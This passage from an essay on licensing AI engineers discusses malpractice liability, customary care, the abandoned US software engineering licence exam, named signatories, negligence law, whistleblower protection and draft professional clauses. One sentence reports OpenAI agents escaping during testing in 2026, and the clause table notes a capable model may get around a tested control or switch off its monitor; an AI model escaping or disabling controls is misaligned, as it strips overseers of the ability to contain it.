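Sharma's examples include the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19 in 2020. A review of 62 models that diagnosed the disease or predicted its course from chest scans found none fit for clinical use. Developers had used bad data and made basic mistakes in training and testing, yet hospitals were already using some tools. Sharma argues that if AI engineers were licensed, such mistakes would count as malpractice, or professional negligence.

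The legal argument starts with people who have no contract with the designer. US courts once generally refused to let them sue, but gradually allowed claims for injuries from defective products and later for some professional mistakes. In 2014, for example, California's highest court let a homeowners' association sue architects it had never hired. A pedestrian hit by the drone can already sue its manufacturer. Malpractice law could also let the pedestrian sue the engineer who approved it. It might cover purely financial losses too, such as those of a job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment model.

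Licensed engineers would get some protection in return. A jury in an ordinary negligence case may decide that a common practice is careless, but the standard in a malpractice case is customary care, meaning what competent members of the profession do, which expert witnesses explain to the court. An engineer who followed accepted practice or a respectable minority view would usually be safe from liability, even if the system hurt someone.

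Sharma also expects licences to help engineers stand up to their employers. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. Similarly, an engineer whose manager wanted to skip the drone's tests under bridge decks could reply that signing off without them would put the engineer's licence at risk. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, so they would have their own reason not to ask engineers to skip tests.

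Sharma argues that voluntary codes can't achieve this, because US courts have refused to recognise "computer malpractice" in an occupation with no licence or enforceable code.

The weakest part of the proposal is customary care, because it protects people who follow bad customs. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing the weather warnings, because neither had a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Under a strict rule of customary care, the owners might have escaped liability. The same rule could protect an engineer who never measures a monitor's false alarms, if most other designers don't either.

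The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that a professional standard suits AI engineers, because the field is young and has no agreed practices. Sharma replies that licensing would force the field to agree on some, and points to the standard manual of psychiatric diagnosis, whose 2013 edition took thousands of experts six years to produce. AI changes too quickly for such a slow process; ChatGPT did not exist six years ago. Standards for AI engineers would probably last longer if they covered habits such as recording test conditions and staging failures, and left the choice of techniques to the engineer.

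### What happened to software licences

The US has already tried to license software engineers. Texas began in 1998, and ACM's council opposed licensing the following year. In 2013 NCEES, the council that runs US engineering exams, introduced a software engineering exam. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), the Texas licensing board, NSPE and two IEEE organisations had helped to develop it. The exam had 81 candidates over five sittings, in a country with more than a million software developers. Only 19 registered for April 2018, and NCEES discontinued the exam after April 2019.

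Very few people took the exam because almost nobody needed the licence. Most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so the drone's designers could do their jobs without one. Customers didn't ask for the licence either. Britain has offered software engineers chartered status for many years, but a British consultant reported that after a decade most developers still didn't consider it important.

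*Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, an article from an ACM task force, asks whether licensing would be practical and whether it would protect the public. The end of the exam is strong evidence that an optional licence attracts few people, but it isn't evidence about safety, because there were far too few licensed software engineers to compare with the rest. Sharma's licence would be compulsory, so engineers would have to take the exam, but it is still unknown whether the licence would make their systems safer.

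### Objections to licensing AI engineers

AI work does not belong to a single profession. Building a drone, for example, takes people who understand machine learning, flight control, cameras and batteries, and few people know all four. A single licensing exam for all of them would be either shallow or too broad to be practical. Sharma would let the licensing board decide whether collecting training data or testing a model counts as AI engineering, and create tiers of licence if necessary.

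Sharma would also exempt research laboratories and open-source projects, since they don't sell anything to the public. That is a serious gap, because some of OpenAI's agents escaped during testing in 2026, before they had been sold. It would be simpler to license only the people who approve systems that could seriously hurt someone, and to count a system as in use during a risky test. The board then wouldn't have to decide who is an AI engineer.

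Another objection is that licences protect insiders. NSPE once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that the ban broke antitrust law, and NSPE's code still carries a note about the ruling. Licensing boards can also set requirements that make little sense. Sharma notes that US states require, on average, ten times as many days of training for cosmetologists as for emergency medical technicians.

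Sharma proposes that up to half of the board be people who don't practise AI engineering, and that a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards. These precautions are sensible, especially because established AI companies would gain if an expensive licence kept out smaller competitors.

Large teams make it hard to say who is responsible. To address this, Sharma draws on the 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. A change to the hanging rods had doubled the load on the connections that failed. An engineer approved the change without checking it properly and later argued that each engineer was responsible for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that whoever seals the final design is responsible for the whole design. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers.

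NSPE's code allows one engineer to sign for the whole of such a project, provided that qualified engineers sign the parts they prepared. For the drone, specialists could sign for the image model, the monitor and the brakes, and a lead engineer could sign for how they work together. Someone has to sign for the combination, because a slow monitor and a 30 m cordon can each look reasonable but be dangerous together.

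Finally, a company could move its engineers to a country that doesn't require licences, since programmers, unlike surgeons, can work from anywhere. Governments can reduce this problem by requiring a licensed engineer to sign off on any system sold in their territory, wherever it was designed. This rule wouldn't reach a foreign developer who publishes a model for anyone to download. It could instead apply to the engineer who builds the model into a product, but that engineer may know much less about the model than its developer does.

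### A named engineer who signs

A government could require a named signatory without creating a new profession. NSPE (2021) asked NIST, the US standards institute, to include such a person in its guidance on AI risk. The signatory would be a licensed engineer or hold a reputable certification, and would have authority to approve or reject a project's methods. NSPE has since called for people who design or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same licensing standards as professional engineers. NSPE's members would benefit from that rule, which is a reason to prefer its earlier, broader proposal.

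In US engineering, the person who signs must be in "responsible charge", which NSPE describes as direct control and personal supervision of the work from conception to completion. Using AI tools doesn't change this requirement. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) emphasises that sign-off is personal and that an engineer can't delegate it to a tool.

Learned components make responsible charge difficult, because nobody directly controls what a model learns. An engineer can't honestly certify that the drone's image model will recognise every cable, but can certify the envelope, the test results, the monitor and the fallback, since people chose or measured all of those. This is another reason to base the duties on what surrounds the model.

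In British banking, a regulator can hold one person responsible for software. Since 2016, senior managers have had to take reasonable steps to prevent failures in the areas assigned to them. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't get to their money. The regulator later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank supervised its supplier properly.

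A signatory without real power would just be someone to blame. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. They charged only the driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, and not the people who had added the one-second delay before braking. A signatory therefore needs access to all the test results, enough time to study them, and the right to stop a release.

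Certification is a cheaper alternative to licensing. A certificate shows that someone has passed a test but, unlike a licence, is not required to do the work. It can become important if large customers require it, as the US Department of Defense does for many of its cybersecurity staff. A council could buy inspection drones only from suppliers whose head of testing has a recognised certificate. The certificate would show what that person knew on the day of the exam, but not whether they had tested the council's drones properly.

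### Negligence law

Injured people can already sue for negligence, whether or not anyone holds a licence. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the damage. A well-known US test from 1947 treats a precaution as reasonable if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, P is the reduction in that probability.

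Suppose a better positioning sensor costs $5,000 per drone and reduces how often a drone hits someone from once every 3,300 flight hours to once every 10,000. For a drone that flies 1,000 hours a year, the annual probability of hitting someone falls by about 0.2. If the average injury costs $200,000, the sensor prevents about $40,000 of harm a year, and designers who left it out would struggle to defend their decision.

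The calculation works only if someone knows P. If the designers never tested the drone beside a bridge, neither they nor the person suing them would know how often it failed there. Courts could give designers more reason to test by treating missing test records as evidence against the company.

Sharma lists further obstacles. Victims may not realise that AI harmed them. Federal courts require a concrete injury, which is hard to show for subtle manipulation or a biased decision. The cause of an error is also hard to prove when nobody fully understands the model. Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, may block some claims about AI-generated text.

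Victims of negligence also rarely sue individual engineers, because an employer is normally liable for mistakes that employees make at work and has more money. This is good for victims but gives engineers less reason to be careful. The EU's new product liability rules also focus on companies. They apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software, and hold manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence.

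Individuals can be held criminally liable, mainly for deliberate wrongdoing. In 2017 a US court sentenced Volkswagen engineer James Liang to 40 months in prison for his part in the company's emissions fraud. Prosecutors also accused the former chief technical pilot for the Boeing 737 MAX of deceiving the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. When hundreds of people contribute to a failure, it is hard to prove that any one of them committed a crime.

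### Protecting people who report problems

All these methods depend on someone disclosing what happened, often an employee with a lot to lose. The ACM code tells members to report signs of dangerous risks, and to consider going outside the organisation if its leaders don't act. It also warns that careless reporting can do harm. IEEE members promise not to retaliate against people who report breaches of its code, but neither body can give someone their job back.

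Some laws protect engineers who report problems. The EU's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger. The law counts a danger as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so an engineer who reported that a drone might hit one pedestrian would have to rely on other laws.

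Regulators can also punish individuals who act against whistleblowers. In 2018 British regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays about £642,000 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns about a senior employee.

Protecting employees from dismissal is not enough if nobody acts on their reports. Five days before the Tempe crash, Uber manager Robbie Miller emailed executives to warn that the company's self-driving cars were often in accidents and that some of its drivers weren't properly trained, but the cars stayed on the road. Employees need an outside authority that is obliged to look into what they report, and a company that receives a safety warning should have to answer it in writing by a deadline.

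### Model clauses

A professional body could adopt the following clauses, and a licensing board or regulator could make them binding on anyone who approves a system. The first covers the duty to state a system's limits:

> Before approving an AI system, a member shall sign and date a statement of the tasks, conditions and permissions for which tests support its use. The statement shall include the failure rate in those tests and every condition in which the member knows the system is unreliable. The member shall promptly correct the statement when new evidence contradicts it.

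The next covers the duty to limit harm:

> A member shall not approve a system that could cause serious harm outside those limits unless separate controls, which the system cannot change, keep the harm below a stated maximum. The member shall make sure that tests of those controls include the conditions likely to trigger them.

| | Stating the limits | Limiting the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Record that proves compliance | Every dated version of the envelope, with the conditions and results of each test | A calculation of the worst harm, and logs of staged failures |
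| Breach | Claiming limits that the tests don't support, or leaving out a known weakness | Approving an untested fallback, or a monitor that the system can switch off |
| Technical gap | Nobody can list every condition that matters, especially for general-purpose models | Some systems have no safe state, and a more capable model may get around a tested control |

A member who measured the drone's positioning error over an open airfield and then approved flights beside steel bridges would clearly breach the first clause. A member who ignored cold weather would also breach it, because the effect of cold on batteries is well known. A member would deserve more leniency over a condition that no competent engineer had yet connected with failure. Disciplinary boards should judge members by what they knew, or should have known, when they signed.

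The second clause suits the online shop's refund agent well. The member can state a maximum loss of $2,000 a day and produce logs of tests in which the payment service refused every request that would have exceeded it, including simultaneous requests from several copies of the agent.

The clause is much harder to apply to a public assistant. Nobody can state the maximum harm from bad advice about chest pain, because it depends on how many people follow the advice and how ill they are. Read strictly, the clause would stop members from approving any general assistant. The clause could include a narrower rule for harm that comes only from what a model tells people. Members would have to publish how often the model gives dangerous answers in realistic tests, and set a rate above which the company must restrict or withdraw the model. This is weaker protection than a spending cap, and companies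 and regulators would argue about which answers count as dangerous.

Both clauses also need support for members under pressure from their employers:

> A member whose employer or client overrules them on either duty shall object in writing and refuse to sign. If people remain in danger, the member shall notify the responsible authority.

The written objection proves that the member complied, and signing anyway is a breach. It is harder to decide how much evidence of danger justifies going to the authorities, because early test results are often uncertain. If 2 of 100 staged approaches fail when the safety case allows only one, the monitor may be too slow or the team may have been unlucky. A monitor that fails once in 100 approaches on average would fail at least twice in a test of this size about 26% of the time. The member should refuse to sign until there are more tests, but doesn't yet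 have good reason to call the regulator. The member would have good reason if the company started flying the drone over people anyway.
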